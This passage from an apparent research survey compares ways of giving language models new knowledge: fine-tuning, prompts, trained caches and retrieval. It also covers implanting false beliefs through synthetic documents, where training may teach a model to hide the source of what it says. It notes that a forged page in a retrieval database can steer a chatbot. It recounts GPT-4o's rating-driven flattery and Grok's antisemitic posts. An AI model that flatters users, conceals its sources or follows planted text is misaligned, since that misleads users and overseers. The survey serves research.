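Neither fine-tuning on the documents nor putting them in the prompt worked well on the held-out categories, and the prompt was barely better. One possible reason is that the prompt didn't always contain the necessary fact. The model handled long prompts poorly, so for the largest datasets the researchers included only a random eighth of the documents, which could easily leave out the one statement about a category.

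On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of the model with 8 billion weights did worse with the documents in context than after plain fine-tuning.

### What training has to predict

If the direction of prediction causes the curse, training a model to predict the first name from the second should remove it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried this on the same celebrities and nonsense comparisons. Before each training sentence, they placed a copy with some words blanked out, such as "___ are more dangerous than glon". The model had therefore already read "glon" when it predicted "femp" in the full sentence.

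Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on reversed questions near zero. With the blanked copies, Gemma-3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, reached 45.0% on the celebrities and 16.7% on the nonsense comparisons. BERT, an older kind of model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, reached 86.4% and 60.2%. When the researchers blanked out other words but never the first name, every score fell to zero.

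The cure did not seem to give the models a single, reversible record of each fact. In both models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably recognise such pairs. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stored a second entry for the reverse direction, though they can't rule out a more complicated link. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) adds mathematical support, proving that in a simplified model, training on forward facts alone leaves the weights needed to answer reversed questions at zero.

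Practice at reversing other facts doesn't help much. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained small models from scratch on 20,000 forward facts and the reverses of all but 200 of them. The models could recite those 200 facts forwards and reverse a fact in their context, but they almost never produced the missing reverses from memory. When the researchers put the relevant training document in the context, the models got most of the missing reverses right. The researchers made sure the right document was there, which a real search system can't guarantee.

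More generally, according to the same paper, training stores a fact in a form suited to the task at hand, and the model often can't use it for a task that the training text only implied. In another experiment, models memorised code tables and could recite them in full, but they couldn't encode a message using entries they had never practised with unless the table was in the prompt.

### Writing out the inferences before training

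Since the model reasons better over text in its context, it can do that reasoning before fine-tuning starts. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase each training sentence and write down its consequences. Their instructions included a worked example that turned "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". With a second set of instructions, they put the whole dataset in the context and asked the model what followed from one document combined with the others. They added all these statements to the fine-tuning set.

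For femp and glon, the new text would include "glon are less dangerous than femp", so fine-tuning on it would train the model to make the missing prediction.

After the repair, fine-tuning scored about as high as context on the celebrities, and higher on the nonsense comparisons, the syllogisms and many of the hierarchy questions. The repair even improved answers to questions that only rephrased a trained fact. Fine-tuning may have overtaken context partly because repeated training made the nonsense words more familiar.

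The extra sentences worked better as separate training examples than together in one document. When a document has just stated a fact, training on a rephrasing of it probably has less effect, much as training has less effect with an inoculation prompt.

Much of the gain probably comes from putting the test answers, or something close to them, into the training text, so this success doesn't show that fine-tuned models have learned to reason from stored facts. That works for a shop that knows what its customers ask, but someone must decide in advance which kinds of inference to write out. A model with the document in its context can make the inference when the question arrives.

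### When fine-tuning wins

A study of invented languages found the opposite advantage. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) wrote grammars that generate strings of symbols, such as the digits 1 to 9. They gave up to 1,024 example strings to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning.

To test a model, they took new strings that obeyed the grammar and changed one symbol in each to break a rule. They then measured how well the model's loss separated the valid strings from the broken ones:

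AUC = P(loss on a random valid string < loss on a random broken string)

Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the context, the average score for each family of models was between 0.59 and 0.78. When both methods used the same examples, fine-tuning scored higher in most models, and the gap grew with the number of examples. In a few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, putting the examples in the context scored almost as high as fine-tuning.

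The two methods did about equally well, however, when the researchers changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the resulting languages without further training. Both coped only with the language closest to the original. Learning from context also depended heavily on the symbols and worked worst with tokens that the model had rarely seen in pretraining, which fits the trouble Gemini had with nonsense names.

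These findings are compatible with the reversal curse, because a grammar is a pattern and the femp sentence is a separate fact. Each of the 1,024 strings is evidence for the same few rules, so the gradient steps reinforce one another, and the test requires the same left-to-right prediction as the training. Only one of the 100 comparisons contains information about femp, and it gives that information in the opposite direction from the one tested.

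Lampinen and colleagues saw the same thing in a small experiment with an invented mathematical procedure that loosely resembles taking a derivative. Putting examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning when there were only a few, but adding more hardly changed the results, while fine-tuning kept improving. A company can expect fine-tuning to work better for teaching its chatbot a house style, which is a pattern, than for teaching it a list of opening hours.

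### Wrong answers about facts the model already had

Learning new facts can also damage a model's knowledge of old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (hallucinations are answers that a model makes up). They asked the model thousands of factual questions, 170 times each, and counted a fact as new if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of the same size with different shares of new facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

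The models learned the new facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes, the new facts had done little harm, mainly because the models had learned so few of them. After 50 passes the models had learned them all, and accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple formula fitted the results well:

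accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / size of set) − 8.3 × (new facts learned / size of set)

It predicts 44.2% accuracy for a model that has learned a set of known facts and 28.6% for one that has learned a set of new ones. In a model fine-tuned only on new facts, accuracy also fell on questions that the original model had always answered correctly, from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

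Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to new questions with "I don't know". When half the questions in the fine-tuning set were new, the model then answered only 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. However, it answered only 36.3% of all the test questions correctly. The change made the model's answers more trustworthy, but the model no longer answered some questions it would have got right.

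In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) favour a different explanation from the researchers' earlier one, which was that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to answer without any basis. They reproduced the effect in newer models, where accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 points, and then varied the names in the new facts. Some were plausible place names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned which country each one was in.

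| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Drop in accuracy on known facts after 10,000 new ones (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Place name with two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Place name with one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Plausible place name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, the plausible names caused a drop of 39 points, while the codes still caused a drop of no more than 4. Both kinds of fact were equally new to the model, so a general habit of making things up can't explain the difference. A shortage of storage space can't explain it either.

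Kaplan and colleagues explain it as interference. Suppose that a training step teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. To a first approximation, its effect on the answer for Milan is

change = η × (push towards "Greece") × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

where η is the learning rate and each k is the model's internal representation of a name. The representations of Bergadena and Milan overlap, so some of the push reaches Milan. The random code gets just as strong a push, but hardly any of it reaches a real city.

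The account is convincing for places, but Gekhman and colleagues had found that learning new facts of one kind also made the model worse at answering questions of quite different kinds. For example, learning where one thing is located made it worse at saying who founded another, and it is less obvious how similar names would cause that.

Interference suggests a remedy. The researchers saved a copy of the model after a first pass over known facts, then penalised later changes in its predictions:

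L = L_new + λ × KL(saved copy ‖ current model)

The KL term measures how far the current model's token probabilities have moved from the copy's. With this penalty, called self-distillation, the drop shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. LoRA didn't protect the old facts as well. Training only the attention layers also preserved them, because the model then learned only 1% of the new facts, so this is an option for customers who only want to teach a format. Fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points with the standard method, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

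### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

A model may repeat a new fact without relying on it for anything else. To try to make the model rely on the fact more widely, researchers use synthetic-document fine-tuning, which trains it on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and reports that all take the fact for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant false facts in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 model. One was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. For each fact, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with the same number of ordinary web pages, which kept the model from bringing up the fact in answers to unrelated questions.

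They compared this with the most persuasive of 20 system prompts stating the same fact. Both methods worked on indirect questions. The models usually reasoned from the false temperature when asked to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.

The prompted and fine-tuned models responded differently when challenged. The researchers told each model that it might have learned something false, asked it to find errors in a text, or had another model argue against the fact for several turns. The prompted model often abandoned the false fact, while the fine-tuned model mostly kept to it, even after long reasoning, and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Training on varied documents generalised better than training on paraphrases of a single description. Like written-out inferences, varied documents probably help by making the model predict the fact from many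 different starting points.

Implausible facts were less firmly implanted. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal states to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These detected most of the implanted facts and missed only the most plausible, such as invented recent events. Passing such tests does not guarantee how the model will respond to further training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) implanted a belief that did well on behavioural tests but failed to override an existing association when later training drew on that association.

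Fine-tuning a separate model for every fact also takes a lot of compute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the same effect with one model that treats any fact in a marked part of its system prompt as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many different false facts, with each document preceded by its fact, and tested it on facts that were not in the training data. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt.

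The original model succeeded on 9% of simple questions, because when it went along with a fact, it nearly always said where the fact came from. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the trained model did almost as well as models fine-tuned on a single fact each, but it abandoned the fact more often when a user objected. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to stop it mentioning the prompt. This raised some scores further, but they acknowledge that it also made those scores less trustworthy, because the model may only have learned to hide its source.

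Their measure suits safety tests in which a model has to treat a fictional situation as real. A shop would judge the same answers differently, because a chatbot that tells a customer "according to our returns policy, you have 45 days" fails the test but names a source the customer can check.

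## Private documents: kept in the prompt, in a cache or in the weights

Most experiments with invented facts use single sentences. An organisation's documents are harder to learn from, because a patient's record or an earnings report can run to several pages, and the answer to a question may be one number in a table. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues at Amazon (2026) gave a model the same documents in six ways and compared its answers. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

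The experiments used about 5,700 questions on five document collections: 20 fictional patient records of about 11,700 tokens each, 407 research papers, 115 stories and articles, 380 earnings reports of about 1,000 tokens each, and 496 technical support notes from IBM. Given no document, the model averaged 24.9 out of 100, and only 2.9 on the earnings reports, so pretraining had supplied few of the answers.

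### Six ways to supply a document

The simplest method is to put the text in the context, which fills an ordinary KV cache. Two of the other methods prepare a smaller KV cache in advance.

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, introduced the first of these. A Cartridge is a short KV cache whose keys and values are themselves trained by gradient steps, while the model's weights stay frozen. Training starts from the ordinary cache of the document's opening tokens. A model writes questions about passages of the document, and the target model answers them with the passage in its context. Training then adjusts the short cache Z until the model gives the same token probabilities without the passage:

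L(Z) = Σ KL( p(· | passage, x; θ) ‖ p(· | x; θ, Z) )

Here x is the question and the answer so far, and KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The trained cache entries need not correspond to real words. Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried training the cache to predict the document's raw text. The model could then recite the document almost perfectly using 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache, but it answered other kinds of question badly.

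Compaction, from Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, involves no gradient steps. The software computes the full cache, records which keys receive the most attention as the model repeats the document, and keeps only some of them. It then gives each remaining key a weight w, chosen so that for typical queries q

Σ (all keys) exp(q·kⱼ) ≈ Σ (kept keys) wⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

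A key with a weight of 40 stands in for about 40 of the original tokens. Finally, the software solves for new values that keep the output of attention close to the original. This takes minutes at most, whereas training a Cartridge can take hours.

The remaining three methods put the document in the weights. Rakotonirina and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 64 to the feed-forward part of every layer, the part that processes each token separately. They also tested full fine-tuning and a method that inserts small new layers and trains only those. All the trained methods, including Cartridges, used the same generated questions and trained the model to match the same probabilities. This objective helped LoRA, which averaged 64.6 with it and 60.9 with the usual next-token training.

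### With the right document already chosen

In the first test, the researchers made a separate cache or weight update for each document and always loaded the right one. Both kinds of cache were half the size of the ordinary cache.

| Method | Patient records | Stories | Research papers | Earnings reports | Support notes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 37.5 | 43.6 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
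| Text in context | 87.4 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| Compaction | 87.7 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Cartridge | 81.1 | 78.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 75.8 | 70.6 |
| LoRA | 75.3 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 74.3 | 64.5 |
| Small added layers | 74.8 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 72.5 | 62.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 69.0 | 72.8 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 | 59.8 |

Keeping the documents in the prompt, in a cache or in the weights made little difference for the support notes. The choice mattered most for the earnings reports, where the model had to find exact figures in tables and combine them in a formula. Full fine-tuning did worst on the collections that penalise badly formatted answers, so some of its deficit may come from a weaker ability to follow instructions rather than from missing knowledge.

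*Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) reports that compaction lost its lead over Cartridges as the caches got smaller. On patient records, compaction's score fell from 87.7 at half size to 46.5 at a hundredth, while Cartridges' score fell only from 81.1 to 77.3. Dense tables are hard for both methods to compress. On earnings reports, compaction scored 19.3 at a twentieth of full size, while Cartridges scored 45.0 at that size and 23.0 at a hundredth.

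The ranking also depends on the model. When Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the test on Google's Gemma-3-12B, text in context averaged 68.9, Compaction 65.2, LoRA 50.8 and Cartridges 37.3. A trained cache therefore may not beat LoRA on an organisation's own model.

### Combining several documents

A deployed system loads several documents in case the first search result is the wrong one. If the documents are stored as text, the system pastes the passages into the prompt one after another. If they are stored as caches or weight updates, it joins the caches or merges the updates.

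Text and Cartridges performed well. On patient records, Cartridges rose from 70.8 with one retrieved passage to 83.2 with ten, because more passages were more likely to include the right patient. LoRA's scores dropped sharply. On earnings reports, it scored 49.0 when the right report was guaranteed, 34.5 with one retrieved passage and 4.9 with three. On support notes, it fell from 57.4 to 23.5. The scores of 4.9 and 23.5 are close to what the model gets with no document, so merging had almost erased what the updates had taught it.

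The reason is visible in the formula for an averaged update:

W′ = W + (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃) / 3

Every token passes through all three updates, in the same proportions whatever the user asks. The update for the relevant document has a third of its intended strength, and the updates for the two irrelevant documents add their own changes. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried three other ways of merging updates, including one that trims small changes and resolves conflicts between them. With five passages, all four methods scored between 5.0 and 5.1 on earnings reports.

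Joined caches don't have fixed proportions. Zweiger and colleagues use the fact that attention over several blocks is a weighted mixture of the output from each block:

output(q) = Σᵢ [Mᵢ(q) / (M₁(q) + M₂(q) + M₃(q))] × outputᵢ(q)

where Mᵢ(q) is the sum of exp(q·k) over the keys k in document i. Suppose a question about one company's revenue gives M = 90 for that company's report and 5 for each of the other two. The right report then supplies 90% of the result. A question about another company changes the shares, because it changes q.

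This makes selection possible but doesn't guarantee it. Hardalov and colleagues trained 20 patient caches separately. With only the right cache loaded, the model scored 73.6, but with all 20 loaded it scored 26.0, well below its score with no record. Nothing in the training had prevented one patient's keys from matching questions about another. The researchers then loaded other patients' caches as distractions in a quarter of the training examples. After this change, the model scored 77.8 with all 20 caches loaded, and their order made no difference. When the cache for the patient in question was missing, accuracy fell to about 30%, which suggests that each cache held its own patient's information.

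Eyuboglu and colleagues earlier reported that separately trained caches could be joined, but they joined only two at a time, which is a much easier test than joining twenty. They measured how well the model predicted reference answers about pairs of companies.

Rakotonirina and colleagues gave their Cartridges this practice with distractions, but not their LoRA updates or compacted caches, so the comparison is partly between training recipes. Compaction also got worse as they added documents, with its score on support notes falling from 65.4 to 26.4. In principle, a LoRA update could learn to do nothing when the question is about another document, since its effect BAx depends on the input x, but the researchers know of no method that achieves this well enough to compete.

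Training one LoRA update on the whole collection avoids the need for merging. This scored 13.0 on earnings reports, better than 4.9 but still poor. In Hardalov and colleagues' experiments, a single Cartridge for all 380 reports did little better, scoring at most 14.1 even with 20,000 tokens or more. Keeping a separate cache for each report worked far better, so part of the advantage comes from storing documents separately and choosing between them when a question arrives.

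Models can also score lower when the prompt holds many documents as plain text. Qwen3-8B scored 87.4 with the right patient's record in its context, but 65.5 with ten patients' records.

### A frozen model that got worse at coding

Loading a Cartridge can weaken a model's unrelated abilities, even though it leaves every weight unchanged. Rakotonirina and colleagues loaded documents' caches and tested the model on school mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. Its scores fell by 6% on average and by 13% in coding. With LoRA, which does alter the model's calculations, the model kept its original scores at every size they tried.

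Removing the cache restores the model exactly, so the model hasn't lost any knowledge, although the researchers call the effect catastrophic forgetting. The cache is part of the context, and its keys compete for attention whenever the model generates a token. Its training covered only questions about one document, so if its entries also attract attention during a programming task, nothing in that training corrects them. Compaction caused no such loss at any size, so the harm probably comes from training the entries rather than shrinking the cache. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest starting Cartridge training from a compacted cache, which might keep the entries closer to those that real text would produce.

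On Gemma-3-12B, loading a Cartridge cut the mathematics score from 88.7 to an average of 36.1, with large differences between caches. The researchers think this damage also explains why Cartridges did so badly on document questions with that model.

Eyuboglu and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. As they made the trained additions larger, accuracy on a broad exam fell from 54.7 to 45.3 with LoRA, but only to 54.3 with a cache. They used Llama models, a different document and a test of general knowledge, whereas most of the loss at Amazon was in coding. Neither result supports a general rule that frozen weights protect a model's other abilities. A customer has to test the model on unrelated tasks with the cache loaded, and can avoid the problem by loading the cache only for questions about the document.

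### A study in which fine-tuning beat retrieval

In January 2026, another comparison came out strongly in favour of fine-tuning. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, collected Wikipedia descriptions of events from 2024 and tested three older models with about 7 billion weights, all trained before then. The questions were multiple-choice, with four options, and required the model to combine several facts. The best of the three models had these scores:

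| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No new information | 0.326 |
| Continued pretraining on the descriptions | 0.392 |
| Retrieval | 0.753 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions with answers | 0.884 |

The result seems to conflict with Amazon's, but the design gave fine-tuning two advantages. Yang and colleagues divided the event descriptions into pieces of 200 tokens. For each piece, one model wrote two questions for training and another model wrote two for testing. A test question therefore usually came from the same few sentences as two training questions, and must sometimes have asked about the same facts. Retrieval also had to find the right passage among all the events.

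Yang and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned model a classification head, which produces one score for each answer option instead of a probability for every token, and trained the model directly to pick the right option. This training could also teach it patterns in machine-written multiple-choice questions, such as what a wrong option tends to look like. The retrieval model was not fine-tuned. Its prompt contained three worked examples, and the researchers took the answer letter to which it gave the highest probability.

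A fairer test would train the same head on questions about other events, then supply the relevant passages through retrieval. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the 13-point gap came from knowledge of the events. The low score for continued pretraining is also hard to interpret. The passages were 1,000 tokens long, but the common training settings cut sequences off at 300, so the model may have missed most of each passage.

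*RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, kept the test documents out of the question training, and retrieval scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning. It used about 170,000 news documents from June and July 2025, which postdate Qwen3's training data. In English, Qwen3-8B scored 6.8% with no documents, 21.4% after LoRA, 26.9% after full fine-tuning and 39.5% with the best retrieval system.

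More elaborate training can outperform retrieval. Xu and colleagues' own method, RING, adds a second set of feed-forward weights for the news and uses reinforcement learning to make the model recall a relevant passage before answering. It scored 35.1% on the 8-billion-weight model and 41.2% in English on a 14-billion-weight model, where the best retrieval system scored 38.3%. Retrieval still outperforms the kinds of fine-tuning most customers can buy.

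### Updating, deleting and restricting documents

Besides accuracy, ease of updating is a reason to keep private documents out of the weights. If a hospital corrects a patient's record, it only has to replace the text in a searchable database, or rebuild that patient's cache in a system with one cache per document. Updating the weights takes another training run, and repeated training damages what the model learned before. When Xu and colleagues added news in stages, from 20,000 documents to 100,000, the accuracy of full fine-tuning fell from about 27% to about 12%. Mixing old training data into each stage made the drop smaller, but accuracy still settled at around 18%.

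Like LoRA files, caches fit only the model that produced them, so they become useless when a supplier retires it.

**Deletion** is simple for text if the organisation finds every copy of a patient's record, including its entries in the search index, any saved cache and any conversation that quoted it. A model trained on the record has no entry to erase. If the organisation trained one LoRA update per patient, it can delete that patient's file, but separate updates fail when the system has to combine documents. If one update covers all the patients, the reliable way to remove a record is to retrain the update without it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that putting knowledge in the weights makes specific information harder to trace and remove.

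Per-user permissions are also easier to enforce when private documents are kept out of the weights. A nurse, for example, may be allowed to see only one ward's records. The search software can check the nurse's rights and pass on only those records, so the model never receives the others and no question can extract them. The same check works if each ward's records are cached separately. Weights trained on every record can't be restricted this way, because the same weights are used to answer every user. The system prompt can instruct the model not to discuss other wards, but the model may not comply.

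Private information is harder to control in a cache than in text. Staff can black out one paragraph of a record before it goes into the context, but they can't find that paragraph in a trained cache. Hardalov and colleagues warn that sensitive details in a cache are difficult to audit or redact, and that nobody knows how much confidential text an attacker could extract from one. They advise organisations to protect caches with the same access controls as the original documents.

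Citation is also easiest with text. The system can record which passages it supplied and show them beside the answer, so a user can check the wording. With caches, the system can still name the documents it loaded, but the exact words are no longer in the model's prompt. This may be why ordinary retrieval scored slightly higher than retrieved Cartridges on IBM's support notes (73.2 to 71.0), where answers often need precise phrases. RING writes out a passage before it answers, but it produces that passage from its weights and may distort the original. A link to a document doesn't prove that the model used it, but it helps users find mistakes in the answer.

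### What each question costs

Text in the context slows a model down because the model has to process it. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how many tokens per second a single H100 processor could generate for many users of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The maximum rate fell 77-fold when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. Storing the documents in the weights avoids this slowdown entirely, since the model reads only the question, and storing them in a cache avoids most of it. According to Rakotonirina and colleagues, loading ten Cartridges takes 30 to 50 milliseconds, while reading the 120,000 tokens of text they replace takes 400 to 800 milliseconds.

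Eyuboglu and colleagues took about 30 minutes on eight H100s, or 14,400 processor-seconds, to train one Cartridge for a long document. If a single processor does the reading, saving 0.35 to 0.77 seconds per question makes up for that training time after roughly 19,000 to 41,000 questions. This is only a rough guide, because the two measurements come from different models and hardware, and it leaves out the memory saved while the model writes its answer. However, a supplier can avoid most of the repeated reading without training by saving the ordinary cache for a prompt that many users share.

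Caches also take up a lot of storage. For Qwen3-8B, caching 1,000 tokens takes about 141 megabytes. A half-size cache of one patient record takes more than 800 megabytes, while the text itself takes about 50 kilobytes.

Retrieval adds its own delay. Xu and colleagues' most accurate system retrieved ten passages and used a second model to choose the best three. It took about 4 seconds to produce the first token of an answer, while the fine-tuned models took less than half a second.

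### When the search misses

*Generation-Augmented Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual problems with searching specialised private documents. Software splits evidence across passages, the search returns text that resembles the question without answering it, and the passages must share limited room in the context.

The Amazon tests were easy for retrieval in this respect, because the right document was among the first ten passages at least 95% of the time. Even so, the model scored at most 75.4 on patient records with retrieved text, compared with 87.4 when it had the whole record. Much of that loss must come from reading only fragments of the record. Retrieved Cartridges matched the 75.4 with about a quarter as many tokens in the context, because each one covered a complete record in compressed form.

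Retrieval loses the most accuracy on questions that depend on several facts. In *From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B answered 43.1% of such questions with the source document in its context, but only 7.3% when a basic search system supplied three passages. The paper's own training method scored 34.4%. On single-fact questions, retrieval scored 70.8% and the training method 54.6%. A better search system might do much better on the harder questions. A more capable model would also help, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all of them when it had the document.

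### When a document contradicts the model

Even when the system finds the right document, the model may still give a different answer from its weights. Hou and colleagues tested this with 252 encyclopaedia pages rewritten to contradict the answers Qwen3-4B already gave. One page gave a well-known video game a different maker and release date. They asked each question five times and counted the questions for which the old answer appeared at least once.

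| How the model received the new version | Questions on which the old answer came back |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 89.9% |
| Whole document in context | 2.5% |
| Retrieval | 8.9% |
| Training, four methods | 24.1% to 47.0% |

Training made the new answer more probable but did not remove the old one. If a company fine-tunes a chatbot on its new prices, the chatbot will probably still quote the old ones to some customers.

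Commercial models also tend to follow a document over their training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked models 450 factual questions, each preceded by a false statement, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

In another version, the conversation already contained the model's own answer when the false statement arrived as a new source. Claude followed the statement 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. A chatbot is thus more likely to use a document that arrives before its first answer than one that arrives as a correction. Well-known facts were harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false statement for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the most popular.

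The wording of the task can reverse the result. When instructed to use their own knowledge, the models followed the false statement between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. When instructed to use only the document, they almost always followed it.

Smaller changes of wording matter in open models. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 of them on contradictions such as "The capital of Poland is London". Rewording the prompt, for example by starting the answer with "Of course", changed how often a model gave the memorised capital by as much as 95 percentage points. Larger models relied more on memory, partly because the smallest had never learned some of the facts. Further training by the developer had no consistent effect. It made Qwen3 models follow the prompt more often and one group of Mistral's models follow it less often.

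When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, all 31 models followed the context more often, with a median gain of 19 points. A shop that wants its chatbot to state an unusual returns policy may therefore do better with a full paragraph than with a line in a table. This is also a security problem, because a model that follows the shop's real policy from its context will usually follow a well-written forgery too. Anyone who can add a page to the database can therefore change what the chatbot tells customers.

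## Two failures in deployed chatbots: one from training on user ratings, one from an edited prompt

Companies that run public chatbots often change the weights and the system prompt, and they rarely publish the details. Two failures in 2025 are better documented than most because the companies explained them. In April, new weights made OpenAI's ChatGPT flatter its users. In July, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X after a software change added old instructions to its prompt.

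### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was one of the main models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. OpenAI regularly replaced the model's weights with versions that had been through further post-training, and it released one such version over April 24 and 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise describes it as endorsing harmful ideas. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

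The fault came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. If the training program adds the signals up, the total reward for answer y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

where each r is a signal and each w is its weight in the total. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The answers a model writes during training have no ratings from users yet, so OpenAI probably used a second model to predict them, though it didn't describe this step.

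A new signal can change which answer scores highest even if the old signals stay the same. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and training then makes flattery more likely in every kind of conversation.

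OpenAI believes something like this happened. The changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People usually rate an answer right after reading it, before they know whether the advice was good.

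The ratings may not have been the only cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and added more recent data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. It published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Why the tests missed it

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users, and the new version generally did well on its automated tests of behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. However, these tests partly count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for getting good ratings, so it would naturally do well.

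The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the A/B test had reacted positively, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's personality block a release, even when the test results are good.

### A quick prompt edit, then the old weights

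By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the update wasn't working as intended. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which reduced the flattery without retraining the model. Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts, which a user had extracted from the chatbot. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

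OpenAI confirmed that the system message's line about the user's vibe did not cause the problem, and other observers told Willison that the line was much older than the problem. The prompt had looked like the cause at first, when Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

On Monday OpenAI began switching ChatGPT back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The company still had the weights from before the update, so it did not have to train the model to stop flattering people. The switch also removed any improvements the update had made.

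### Grok's sixteen hours on X

People on X can ask Grok a question by tagging it in a post, and it replies in public. Its context includes that post, earlier posts in the thread and instructions from xAI. In May 2025, an employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to those instructions without approval, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Grok repeated such claims in public until xAI disabled it.

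The July posts were worse. Grok named Hitler as the best person to deal with a supposed problem, treated Jewish surnames as a sign of extremism and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour. Burke (2025) reported on July 9 in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* that xAI was removing the posts.

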